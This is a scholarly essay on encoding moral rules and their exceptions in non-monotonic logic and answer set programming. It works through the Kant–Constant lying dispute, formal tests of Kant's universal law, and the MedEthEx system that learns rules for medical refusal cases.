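Here "ban" means that there must be no fence, and "paint" means that any fence must be white. The only answer set contains "ban", "paint" and "offence", so Nora has done wrong and should also paint her fence white. If we add the fact "seaside", "ban" and "offence" disappear. The program gets both cases right because whoever wrote it already knew that the sea was the exception and the fence was not, and so mentioned the sea but not the fence in the rule for the ban.

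### The visitor at the door

Suppose that the postman is hiding in Nora's kitchen and someone knocks and asks where he is. Nora has a rule against lying that allows for exceptions:

```
forbidden :- asked, not exception.
exception :- murderer.
asked.
```

Here "forbidden" means that Nora must not lie, and "murderer" means that the visitor wants to kill the postman. At first she knows only that someone has asked. Then she looks through the window, sees that the visitor is Karl with a gun, and adds the fact "murderer". The table lists the guesses worth checking.

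| Facts | Guess | Is the first rule in the reduct? | What follows from the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asked | asked, forbidden | yes, as "forbidden :- asked" | asked, forbidden | yes |
| asked | asked, exception | no | asked | no |
| asked, murderer | asked, murderer, forbidden | yes, as "forbidden :- asked" | asked, murderer, exception, forbidden | no |
| asked, murderer | asked, murderer, exception | no | asked, murderer, exception | yes |

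Each version of the program has exactly one answer set. Nora must not lie before she looks through the window, but the prohibition no longer holds afterwards.

The second answer set doesn't contain the conclusion that Nora may lie, or that she ought to. Either conclusion requires a further rule, such as "permitted :- exception" or "obligatory :- exception", and people who agree about the exception may disagree about which rule to add. The result also depends on what Nora can find out, so if Karl hides the gun and says he has a parcel to return, the program still forbids the lie. Replacing "not exception" with "-exception" would create the opposite problem, because the program wouldn't forbid the lie until Nora had proved that her visitor was harmless.

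Exceptions are also easy to write badly. In Wright's example of the minor, a programmer might let each statute give way to the condition of the other:

```
punish  :- killed, not minor.
-punish :- minor, not killed.
killed.  minor.
```

The two facts then disable both rules, and the court gets no guidance. If each rule gives way only to the opposite conclusion, as a normal default does, the program has two answer sets, one in which the court ought to punish the girl and one in which it ought not to. Wright prefers this version because it shows the court what it has to decide.

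### What Kant and Constant disagreed about

The example of the murderer at the door comes from a dispute of 1797. The writer and politician Benjamin Constant attacked the view that it would be wrong to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. He thought that no society could survive if people applied the duty of truthfulness without qualification. He argued that we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that "no one has a right to a truth that harms others". Constant thus justified his exception with a principle rather than simply declaring the lie innocent.

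Kant replied in a short essay, *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, that the duty to be truthful in one's declarations holds unconditionally. A lie wrongs humanity in general, even if it harms nobody in particular, because it weakens the trust that all contracts depend on. He also argued that a liar can be held responsible for what the lie leads to. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is out, and your friend has slipped out without your knowledge. If the murderer leaves and meets him in the street, you can rightly be held responsible for his death. If you had told the truth as you knew it, no court could blame you for what followed.

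Wright thinks most readers misunderstand Kant when they take him to mean that lying to the murderer would be morally wrong. She points to a footnote where Kant says he is discussing a "duty of right", a duty that the law may enforce. On her reading, he is defending something like the law against perjury. Courts could not work if witnesses were free to lie whenever they thought it would do good, so the legal duty has no exception for good intentions. Kant did not ask whether a person might have strong ethical reasons to lie.

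Her reading explains the footnote and the word "declarations" well, but it fits the example less well. The murderer asking at the door for his victim isn't taking testimony, and Kant accepted the example and argued about it in detail. Even if the duty is a legal one, he seems to have thought it applied in this case.

### Three programs for one lie

In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) wrote answer set programs for three positions on this lie. He moved the example to occupied France, where someone is hiding a friend from the Gestapo. He hoped default rules could reconcile people who believe in general moral principles with people who trust only judgments about particular cases, since a default can forbid lying in general and still allow a particular lie.

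Ganascia's Aristotelian program chooses the least unjust action. The programmer states what each action leads to and which things are worse than others, and an action is unjust if its worst consequence is worse than that of an alternative. Ganascia entered that telling the truth leads to a murder, and that lying and murder are both bad. The speaker then told the truth in half the answer sets and lied in the other half. When Ganascia added a line preferring a lie to a murder, only the lies remained. He admits that the programmer has to state this preference "without any justification".

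Wright discusses the journal version of this work, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* (2007), and reports that the Aristotelian program requires telling the truth. This looks like a slip, because the rule she quotes makes a lie worse than anything except a murder.

The Kantian program doesn't use preferences between actions. If "I" adopt the maxim of lying when asked a question, a rule extends the maxim to everybody. Another rule makes anyone with that maxim untrustworthy, and a constraint requires that there be at least one person whom one can trust. Universal lying violates the constraint, which eliminates every answer set with a maxim of lying, so the speaker has to give his friend up to the murderer. A single liar doesn't violate the constraint. Ganascia adds a rule by which a man called Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder, and the only result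 is that nobody trusts Peter. In the printed code, the rule that defines an ideal world contains a "not" that makes a world ideal if it contains somebody one can't trust, but Ganascia's explanation makes it clear that he meant somebody one can trust. If the only choice were between general maxims of lying and truth-telling, the "not" would make the program rule out truth-telling instead of lying.

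To model Constant's position, Ganascia returns to the Aristotelian program and replaces the test for injustice with two principles. One should tell the truth unless the hearer does not deserve it, and one should lie if he does not. A hearer does not deserve the truth if its worst consequence would be worse than a lie. All the answer sets now contain the lie, Ganascia remarks, even though nobody has specified that lying is better than denouncing a friend.

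The remark is true but misleading. The general statements in the Aristotelian program make a murder worse than anything it has not been declared better than, and they do the same for a lie. The program could not decide because these statements imply both that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than murder. The rule about deserving the truth checks only whether the murder is worse than the lie, but the reverse comparison would also have come out true. Ganascia did not have to state the preference separately because he had built it into the rule by choosing which comparison to check.

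Wright objects instead that this program has no answer set in which the speaker tells the murderer the truth. Constant argued that we don't owe the murderer the truth, which leaves us free to tell it anyway.

She is harsher about the Kantian program. She thinks it turns the categorical imperative into a rule about consequences, in which a loss of trust is so bad that nothing can compensate for it. Ganascia's description of a society with a right to lie as a "nightmare" supports her. In his defence, a constraint rules out a set of conclusions, much as a contradiction would, rather than weighing a bad outcome against good ones. But lying contradicts something in this program only because Ganascia added the requirement that somebody be trustworthy. Kant thought the contradiction came from the maxim itself, and the program doesn't show that it does.

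### A duty of truthfulness that nothing defeats

Wright's own program treats the case as a conflict of legal duties. Someone under oath can prevent harm to another person by lying about where that person is. Three rules apply:

1. In testimony, one must tell the truth.
2. To prevent harm, one may lie.
3. To prevent harm, one must lie.

Each rule has a general escape clause that lets the program set it aside. Wright adds that whatever is obligatory is permitted, and that an act and its opposite can't both be obligatory. There are eight ways to set aside some, all or none of the three rules. Three of them are contradictory because they keep rule 1 together with rule 2, rule 3 or both. A fourth, which keeps only rule 3, fails because a witness who must lie is also permitted to lie, so rule 2 can't be set aside while rule 3 stands. Wright also excludes setting aside all three rules, because the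 court would then have made no ruling, and this leaves three answer sets.

| Rules set aside | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | The witness must tell the truth |
| 1 | The witness must lie |
| 1 and 3 | The witness may lie but need not |

Up to this point the program hasn't favoured any of the three. If a court decides that good intentions do not excuse perjury, the programmer makes perjury a fixed exception to rules 2 and 3, and only the first ruling survives. Wright thinks Kant would have taken a shorter route and written rule 1 without any escape clause. In the program for Nora's visitor, that would mean replacing the first line with

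```
forbidden :- asked.
```

In code, Kant's rule against lying differs from Constant's only in leaving out the words "not exception". Adding "murderer" to Kant's program therefore does not change the prohibition.

Wright uses the same method for criminal law. A killing may meet the definition of murder and also count as self-defence, which gives two answer sets. The common law justifies such killings, so she adds self-defence as a fixed exception to the rule against murder. If the killer was insane, the conflict returns and she adds another exception. She keeps the general escape clause for conflicts nobody has thought of yet. This is the familiar series of "unless" clauses, but a legal system at least has someone with the authority to add more.

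For the same reason, Wright does not want programs to prefer the more specific rule automatically. Suppose that killers should be punished, that all soldiers are killers and that soldiers should not be punished. Preferring the more specific rule would exempt every soldier, including one whose killings were war crimes. American law has its own complicated rules about which law takes priority, and she argues that courts and legislatures, not programmers, should interpret them.

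Nothing defeats the duty of truthfulness in Wright's program, yet the program does not forbid the lie to the murderer. It counts a statement as testimony only if the speaker is under oath, and Nora has sworn no oath at her front door. If we remove the oath from the facts, the duty of truthfulness no longer applies, and Nora may lie in both of the remaining answer sets. Wright might not mind this, since she thinks Kant was not discussing the ethics of that lie, and she includes a legal duty to prevent harm only for illustration.

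### Who supplies the exception

Wright objects that Ganascia's Aristotelian and Kantian answer sets "merely reflect normative choices" that he made when he wrote the programs. The same is true of every program in this section, including hers, because someone has to decide whether the first rule allows exceptions. Like default logic, a solver guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the rules.

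Wright answers that a legitimate public authority should make the choice and that the program should only show what the choice is. This division of labour is reasonable for perjury, but it doesn't help Nora, who has to decide what to tell Karl before any court can sit and may want to know what is right even if the law leaves her free.

The programs still have some value, and Ganascia suggests using them in teaching because they show everything that a moral system implies in a given case and expose assumptions that its author left unstated. He found one such assumption in writing the rules for lying. His Kantian rule needs only a speaker, but Constant's also needs a hearer, because it depends on what that hearer deserves. Kant treats a statement as addressed to the whole world, while Constant treats it as passing between two people. One could notice this without a computer, but anyone writing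 the rule has to decide whether it includes a hearer.

Some later programs require less from the programmer than Ganascia's, in which a hand-typed line states that telling the truth leads to a murder. Other programs leave even less to work out than his does. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote into the description of each action whether it involved an intentional killing, so their program only had to check the description to apply the prohibition on intentional killing.

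Fiona Berreby and two colleagues set out to have the program, rather than the programmer, do the moral reasoning, an aim they first stated in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015). *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides the task into four models. The first works out what happens and the second traces what caused what; neither contains any ethics. The third assesses which events are good or bad, and the fourth assesses which actions are permissible.

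In the causal model, a fact is a consequence of the event that brought it about, and an event is a consequence of the facts that made it possible. In Nora's case, the programmer would enter that an answer gives the visitor information, that a person with this information can find the postman, and that an armed man who finds his target can shoot him. The program would then derive that the postman's death is a consequence of Nora's answer. If a locked door stood between the postman and Karl, the program would no longer derive this, and the programmer would not have to rewrite the rule about lying.

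Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, explain why the way a program represents causation matters for the moral verdict. If the programmer makes death a built-in effect of pulling the trolley's switch, the program can't distinguish pulling it from shooting someone. Some programs avoid this by comparing the world before and after the action, but they then attribute a death to the person at the switch even if a hitman shot the victim before the trolley arrived.

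Sarmiento and colleagues use a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In their example, two factories discharge waste into a lake, and the waste from either one is enough to leave a village without drinking water. If both discharge at once, both are causes, even though the village would have lost its water if only one had discharged. If the first factory's waste has already done the damage, only the first is a cause. A programmer who had to write the blame into the program by hand could easily get such cases wrong.

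These programs depend on people to supply their moral rules. In the framework of Berreby and colleagues, someone has to enter the list of rights or values and the actions that duty forbids. The causal model can establish that Nora's honest answer would lead to a death, but the rules of right and wrong that somebody added to it determine whether that is a reason to lie.

Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, show how much can depend on the wording of the exception. Their case comes from Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Pablo's captors want to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is with his family but says Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and keeps Ramon safe for the moment. Under more pressure, Pablo says Ramon is in the cemetery. He thinks this is false too, but Ramon has moved there, and the captors find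 and kill him.

An absolute rule against lying forbids both statements. One version of Constant's exception permits both, because it allows a lie whenever the hearers are hostile and so do not deserve the truth. A stricter version also requires that the lie turn out better than honesty would have. It permits the first lie but forbids the second, because of a fact Pablo did not know. Kant's example of the friend who slips out of the house raises the same difficulty, and Kant used it to argue for telling the truth. Someone who thinks Pablo did nothing wrong in the cemetery lie would choose the first version, or rewrite the second so that it refers to what Pablo could foresee, and the solver will accept any of these rules.

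## Kant's universal-law test as a computation

Programmers wrote both the rule against lying and its exceptions into the programs for the lie to the murderer. Kant's universal-law test seems to offer a way to avoid this, because it does not refer to any particular kind of act. A machine that could take a maxim, simulate everyone acting on it and check for a contradiction would work out which acts are wrong without needing a list of duties or exceptions.

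### Three designs for a Kantian machine

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers 2011), first published in 2006, considers three designs for a machine that reasons by Kant's ethics. The philosopher Thomas Powers thinks Kant's ethics is a good candidate for this because rules are easy to compute with and the universal-law test looks like a procedure. He asks only for a simulacrum of ethical deliberation, and adds that "a great many humans do no better".

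In the design Powers calls "mere consistency", the machine takes a maxim and some facts, makes straightforward deductions from them, and labels the action forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The result depends heavily on which facts it is given. For example, the maxim of false promising yields a contradiction only if somebody has entered the fact that trust would collapse if everyone lied. Without such background facts, the machine would forbid only obviously absurd maxims, such as borrowing money that nobody lends.

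In the commonsense design, the machine takes in the maxim, the facts and some background rules about how people and things normally behave. It reasons with a non-monotonic logic such as Reiter's and returns a verdict that a new fact may overturn.

The coherency design starts with all the maxims the machine already accepts and a new candidate. Powers compares it to belief revision, the theory of how a reasoner should change her beliefs when she learns something that contradicts them. In the usual version, she gives up enough old beliefs to remove the contradiction, then adds the new one. The machine would likewise return a revised system of maxims. Suppose that Nora already accepts "keep every promise" and wants to add "help injured strangers when nobody else can". At the roadside she can't follow both, so she has to narrow or drop one of them, and coherence alone doesn't determine which.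 Dyoub and colleagues say it is unclear how a machine could carry out such an update. A swindler's maxims may also be coherent with each other, and conflict only with a maxim of honesty that someone tries to add.

Powers did not build any of these machines. Bentzen and Lindner (2018) note in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that he gives no details of a formalization, and they describe formalizing the universal-law test as still an open problem. The worked examples that follow illustrate his designs, but he did not write them.

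### Self-love as a strict law and as a default

Suppose the machine tests a maxim by adding its universal law to a knowledge base and looking for a contradiction. As before, I(x) means that x expects more ill than pleasure from living on, and D(x) means that self-love moves x to end x's life. We omit the times because they don't matter here. Under the mere consistency design, the knowledge base could contain Kant's premise as the strict law ∀x ¬D(x) and the fact I(man). Adding the universal law of the man's maxim, ∀x (I(x) → D(x)), produces the same contradiction as before, so the machine forbids the maxim, as Kant does.

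But this proof did not depend on the universal law. The man's own act, D(man), contradicts the strict law whatever anyone else does, so the machine would have rejected the maxim even without assuming that everyone follows it.

A single fact can also make the knowledge base inconsistent. Suppose someone adds the fact that self-love led one actual person, h, to end their life. The knowledge base then contains both D(h) and ¬D(h) before anybody proposes a maxim, so the machine finds a contradiction whatever universal law it adds. It therefore forbids both paying one's debts and leaving them unpaid.

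Under the commonsense design, Kant's premise becomes a normal default:

Person(x) : ¬D(x) / ¬D(x)

For any person, the machine assumes that self-love does not end their life, as long as this is consistent with what it knows. The report about h no longer causes a contradiction, because the default can't apply to h, though it still applies to everyone else.

Adding the universal law doesn't produce a contradiction either, which is a problem for Kant's argument. With the law added, the facts imply D(man), that the man ends his life, so the default can't apply to him. The default does apply to Nora, about whom the machine has no specific information. The machine derives ¬D(Nora), that she doesn't end her life, and then uses the universal law to derive ¬I(Nora), that she has reasonable prospects. These conclusions are all consistent with one another.

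Choosing a different normal default would not help, because a theory whose defaults are all normal always has an extension. So if the facts and the universal law are consistent with each other, the machine will find a consistent set of conclusions. Because the premise is a default, it allows exceptions, and neither a real suicide nor the universalized maxim contradicts it.

If we had the machine treat a blocked default as a contradiction, it would forbid Nora to help the stranger, because a world in which everyone stops for injured strangers blocks the default that people keep their appointments. A better repair is to add a strict premise that no feeling whose function is to further life can end life as a matter of natural law. A single suicide is not a natural law, so this premise is consistent with the report about h and still yields Kant's verdict. But Kant's critics reject this premise,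 so a programmer who added it would be taking Kant's side.

### Why false promising is different

False promising fares better under the commonsense design. Let a program contain these rules:

```
believed :- promise, not distrust.
money    :- promise, believed.
distrust :- general_lying.
promise.
```

In this program, a lender believes a promise unless there is reason for distrust, a believed promise brings money, and general lying causes distrust. When the borrower makes a promise, the only answer set is {promise, believed, money}. If we add the fact that Karl once lied to a lender, "believed" and "money" remain, because no rule connects one lie with distrust. If we instead add "general_lying", which represents the universal law, the answer set becomes {promise, general_lying, distrust}, so the borrower still promises but no longer gets the money.

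We can now state Korsgaard's practical reading of Kant as a test: a maxim fails if its purpose is among the conclusions before we add the universal law but not afterwards. The test requires a non-monotonic logic, because in classical logic adding the universal law could never remove the conclusion that the borrower gets his money.

The universal law blocks a default in both of Kant's examples, but only the false promiser's plan depends on that default. The two encodings therefore reproduce Korsgaard's objection that the man considering suicide out of despair has no stake in the system of natural purposes.

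| Premise | Effect of one actual counterexample | Effect of the universal law |
|---|---|---|
| Self-love never ends life (strict law) | The knowledge base is inconsistent and every maxim fails | Contradiction |
| Self-love normally does not end life (default) | The default does not apply to that person | The default does not apply to people with bleak prospects, and the purpose is still achieved |
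| Lenders normally believe promises (default) | None | Lenders stop believing, and the purpose fails |

The program gets the right result for false promises partly because its author wrote in the assumption that general lying causes distrust and a single lie does not. Such an assumption can be false of some practices. In Millgram's example, passengers go on trusting airline timetables that the airlines can't keep. But the assumption is a factual claim, so people can check it without settling any moral question.

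### Olson's logic

The computer scientist Taylor Olson has made the most detailed attempt so far to formalize the test. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a logic that takes a maxim and background facts and returns a moral verdict. People have to supply the facts, but none of them is supposed to be a moral fact.

Olson writes a maxim as For(φ₁, φ₂), which means "I will do φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂". The first part may also be an omission. In the running example, Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan with a false promise to repay:

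For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The universalization step replaces names with variables. The agent, and anybody named in the purpose, becomes "every". Anybody named only in the action becomes "some". Karli's maxim turns into

∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))),

or "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody". Without this step, the law would have the whole world borrowing from Jan.

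Writing M for the maxim, UL(M) for its universal law, a for the agent and Γ for the background facts, the test is:

M is permissible if and only if Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥.

In words, the agent wills that everyone should act on the maxim and also wills to act on it herself, and the maxim passes if no contradiction follows. The proofs rely on a few rules about rational agents:

- Nobody wills a thing and its opposite.
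- Whoever wills something also wills what it implies.
- Whoever acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose.
- If someone acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose.
- Whoever wills anything is alive.

Olson then proves three maxims impermissible.

| Karli's maxim | Background facts | What Karli wills |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Somebody else wants travel money. A promise brings money only if the lender believes it. Lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. | That her promise brings money and that it does not |
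| Murder the other candidate to get a job and hold it securely | Somebody else wants the job over Karli. Murder secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer. | That the murder secures the job and that it does not |
| Help nobody, to have time for leisure | Everybody wants leisure. Nobody can live without help from somebody else. | That she is alive and that she is not |

The contradictions about promising and murder concern Karli's own purpose, so Olson classes them as contradictions in conception, which yield perfect duties. The contradiction about helping concerns life itself, which all willing requires, so Olson classes it as a contradiction in the will and derives the imperfect duty to help somebody at some time. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible. Taken strictly, the formula for this duty therefore has the odd result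 that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure*.

Including the purpose in the maxim can also make some exceptions unnecessary. A rule against harming people would need an exception for surgeons. In Olson's logic, a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save his life has a different maxim from someone who cuts a rival to get the rival's job. The surgeon's method would still work if every surgeon used it, so her maxim passes the universal-law test without an explicit exception for surgery.

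### One broken promise

The premises about promising are as strict as the law that self-love never ends life, and they have the same weakness. Suppose Karl once borrowed money on a false promise, and we add this fact to Olson's. Nora now wants to borrow her fare from Paul and intends to repay him.

1. Karl made a false promise.
2. So nobody believes any promise to repay, because lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.
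3. So no promise to repay brings anyone travel money, because a promise brings money only if the lender believes it.
4. Nora wills to act on her maxim, so she wills that her promise should bring her money.
5. She also wills whatever her maxim implies, given the facts. Given step 3, she therefore wills that her promise should *not* bring her money.
6. Nobody wills a thing and its opposite, so there is a contradiction.

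Nora's honest promise is therefore impermissible because Karl once told a lie. Adding facts to Γ can create a contradiction but can't remove one, so it can make a permissible maxim impermissible but never the reverse. Nora's duty to meet Paul returned when the ambulance arrived, but Olson's logic can produce such a result only if someone changes the maxim or withdraws a fact.

Olson's theorem about false promising also doesn't need the universal law. If Karli acts on her maxim, she makes a false promise and it brings her money. This implies that Jan believes her, which in turn implies that nobody makes false promises, including Karli. Her maxim therefore contradicts the background facts even if she is the only liar. Kant's complaint was that a lone liar can succeed by relying on trust that other people maintain, but these premises rule that out. The proofs about murder and helping are better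 in this respect because they do depend on the universal law. Without it, Karli's rivals need not share her maxim and threaten her life, and other people may still help her.

Step 5 uses a rule that is itself suspect. In Olson's proofs, an agent who wills something also wills whatever it implies given the background facts. If the stranger lies injured by the road, then "if Nora has coffee, a stranger lies injured" counts as true, so if Nora wills to have coffee, she also wills the injury. Most people would distinguish what she wills from what she merely knows to be true.

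Olson does not apply the logic to suicide, but its rules are strong enough to forbid it. If a man's maxim is to end his life for release from suffering, and we add the fact that whoever ends their life is not alive, the logic yields a contradiction. Acting on the maxim means that he is not alive, but also that he wills the release, and whoever wills anything is alive. The proof doesn't need a premise about self-love or a universal law. It works for any purpose, so it would also forbid Curtius's leap, a case Kant left open. The verdict is an artifact of the notation, which cannot express that a man is alive when he forms his will and dead afterwards.

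Olson's logic is also stricter than it needs to be because it adds a default assumption, in the style of negation as failure, that a maxim is impermissible if the machine can't prove it permissible. To prove a maxim permissible, the machine has to show that no contradiction follows from it, and no general procedure can establish this for every set of statements in a logic with "all" and "some". A machine that ran out of time would have to answer "impermissible". If it ran out of time both on going to the café for company and on staying away for company, both would be impermissible and, by Olson's definition of obligation, also obligatory.

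### "Most" and "few"

Olson acknowledges the difficulty with strict premises. Citing Powers, Olson says that the practice of promising survives occasional defeats, and that the standard quantifiers "all" and "some" can't express this. Olson plans to add quantifiers for "most" and "few".

The obvious change is a rule that lenders believe promises only if *few* people make false ones. Karl's lie then leaves trust intact, and Nora may borrow her fare. Karl's maxim no longer contradicts the facts on its own, so the universal law is now needed to produce a contradiction.

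However, the proof against Karli now has a gap. Under the universal law, everyone who wants travel money lies, but Olson's facts include only one other person who wants it, and two liars are too few for the proof to work. To restore it, someone has to add that a great many people want travel money, which is probably true. But if Karli wanted the money for a harpsichord, her maxim might pass, because lenders might hardly notice if everyone who wanted a harpsichord lied to them. Under the strict premise, her maxim failed whatever she wanted to buy.

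The premise that somebody else wants travel money already has a weak defence. Olson admits that it is a strong assumption but justifies it by saying that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her aim. But her being unable to rule out other would-be travellers doesn't show that there are any. By the same reasoning, she could assume that some lender would believe her whatever happened, since she can't be certain that none would.

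### A theorem prover and a formula about persons

Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) formalized the universal-law test before Olson did. It uses a dyadic deontic logic, in which obligations are conditional, so O(B/A) means that B is obligatory given A. Singh's version runs in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Given a description of an action, the system proves that the action is obligatory, permissible or prohibited. Like Olson, Singh follows Korsgaard's practical reading. Olson claims to improve on Singh's version by deriving ineffectiveness from causal laws and rules about the will, and by separating contradictions in conception from contradictions in the will.

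Singh's central rule is that a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalizable. Singh limits the rule to well-formed maxims because Singh discovered that it becomes inconsistent if it also covers badly formed ones. Singh says the philosophical literature does not discuss this condition, but argues that it makes philosophical sense because a badly formed maxim can't accurately represent any action.

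This is a good argument for using a theorem prover, because philosophers had discussed the test for two centuries without stating the condition. A similar check on Olson's facts, including Karl's lie, would expose the result about honest borrowing. But Isabelle can't determine whether lenders stop believing promises after one lie, or after a thousand.

Bentzen and Lindner formalize Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means, rather than his universal-law test. Their models record which actions cause which consequences, which consequences are the agent's goals, and whether each event affects each person for better or worse. On one of their two readings, an action treats a person as a means if something that brings about the goal affects that person. On the other, it does so if any direct consequence of the action affects that person. An action treats a person as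 an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

One of their examples is Bob, who wants to end his life because he is in great pain. They enter death as his goal. The act affects Bob, so it treats him as a means. He can't benefit from a goal that destroys him, so the act is impermissible. If Bob instead has a leg amputated to survive, the goal benefits him and the amputation is permissible, even though it harms him.

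The model needs no premise about self-love, but the modeller has to decide what Bob's goal is. If we enter relief from pain as the goal and record relief as good for Bob, the same definition permits the act. Bentzen and Lindner would presumably answer that relief can't benefit someone who no longer exists. That is a substantial claim about death, and the modeller makes it when listing who benefits from what.

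The definition is also demanding. If Bob gives Alice flowers only so that Celia will enjoy seeing her pleased, he acts impermissibly, because Alice's happiness is not among his goals. Bentzen and Lindner accept this as a distinctive feature of Kant's principle. They also accept that a taxi passenger must include the driver's earnings among the aims of the journey.

### Describing the maxim

Olson assumes that somebody has already identified the maxim, and calls this a serious limitation.

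Too much detail in a maxim makes the test useless. Suppose Karli's maxim is to make a false promise when she needs money, her name is Karli, it is the first Tuesday in October and she is wearing a green hat. If everyone in those circumstances did the same, there would be one false promise, and trust would survive it. Anybody can get any act through the test by adding details until the universal law covers nobody else. Philosophers call this the *tailoring objection*. Singh includes circumstances in maxims and mentions the objection in a footnote.

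Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim for this reason, but agrees that context matters to moral reasoning and plans to find a safe way to include it. The problem remains, because Karli can put the details into her purpose instead, as with the harpsichord. The strict premise about trust happened to block this, but only by treating a single lie as enough to make all promises fail. Once "few" replaces "nobody", a false promise can pass the test if its purpose is unusual enough.

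Too little detail is just as bad. Olson points out that Karli could truthfully describe the murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells. That maxim may well pass, since people also destroy collections of cells when they peel potatoes. Olson also mentions Oedipus, who didn't know that the man he killed was his father, so his own description of the act left out the most important fact.

Describing an act as an omission can also change the result. Karli could describe the same swindle as not repaying Jan in order to have travel money. Jan's name appears only in the action, so Olson's universalization step replaces it with "some", and the law becomes "everyone who wants travel money fails to repay somebody". Honest people already satisfy this law, since they never repay the billions of people they owe nothing. Olson's background facts don't contradict it, so the maxim passes.

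A programmer could forbid details such as names, dates and hats. But the stranger's injury is also a detail, and it must stay in Nora's maxim for the machine to work out why she may miss her appointment. Excluding the hat while keeping the injury requires knowing that injuries matter morally and hats do not. Olson intends to explore solutions proposed by the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill, but concedes that choosing the right description probably still requires moral intuition and judgment.

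## Learning the exceptions from judged cases

Other researchers have asked people to judge whole cases, rather than describe an act for a machine to test, and have used a program to infer the rule behind their verdicts. Such a program might learn when one duty yields to another without anyone stating the exception.

Ross left considered opinion to settle conflicts between duties. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this lets people do whatever they like and then declare that the duty supporting their choice was the most important. Their program, MedEthEx, infers a ranking from cases on which ethicists agree.

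### Four patients who refuse treatment

MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a doctor recommended. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: to prevent harm, to benefit the patient and to respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

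Each action gets a score for each duty, a whole number from −2 to 2. For harm, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the doctor could have prevented, and 2 means it will probably prevent such harm. The scores for benefit similarly measure changes in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the doctor believes it is fully autonomous, and 1 if she does not.

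The program learned from four cases. Each number in the table is the right action's score minus the other action's score.

| Patient | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Refuses a drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
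| Has incurable cancer, has convinced himself that he does not, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Refuses simple surgery for a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The program can't give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results, because the religious patient and the cancer patient would require contradictory weights. Let h, b and a be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. Autonomy must outweigh the other two duties for the religious patient, so 3a > 4h + 4b. They must outweigh autonomy for the cancer patient, so 2h + 2b > 2a, and therefore 4h + 4b > 4a. Together these give 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has any positive weight. A fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a doubtful one, but it makes the harm irrelevant, much as Colin's promise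 excluded the harm to public education.

### The rule that MedEthEx learned

Anderson and colleagues used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule satisfied by every positive example and no negative one. The four cases were the positive examples, and swapping the two actions in each case gave four negative ones. The program starts with a rule under which any action is preferable to any other. It then raises the minimum differences that the rule requires until no negative example meets them. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds an alternative set of minimums that the excluded example meets.

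In the resulting rule, one action is preferable to another if the differences in its favour meet all the minimums in at least one row:

| Row | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | any | 3 |
| B | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| C | 1 | any | −2 |
| D | any | 3 | −2 |

In words, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

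Suppose Paul has an infected cut and refuses an antibiotic because a friend wrongly told him that it destroys the kidneys. His doctor expects that going without it will cause some harm, but not severe harm, and won't otherwise affect his quality of life. Trying again to persuade him scores (1, 0, −1) and accepting his refusal scores (−1, 0, 1), so the difference in favour of trying again is (2, 0, −2). This meets row C, and the opposite difference, (−2, 0, 2), meets no row, so the doctor should try again.

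If she corrects Paul's mistake and he still refuses, now because of religious beliefs he has held for years, accepting his refusal scores 2 for autonomy. The difference in favour of accepting becomes (−2, 0, 3), which meets row A, so she should leave him alone. A new fact has overturned the earlier conclusion, although nobody wrote an "unless" into the program.

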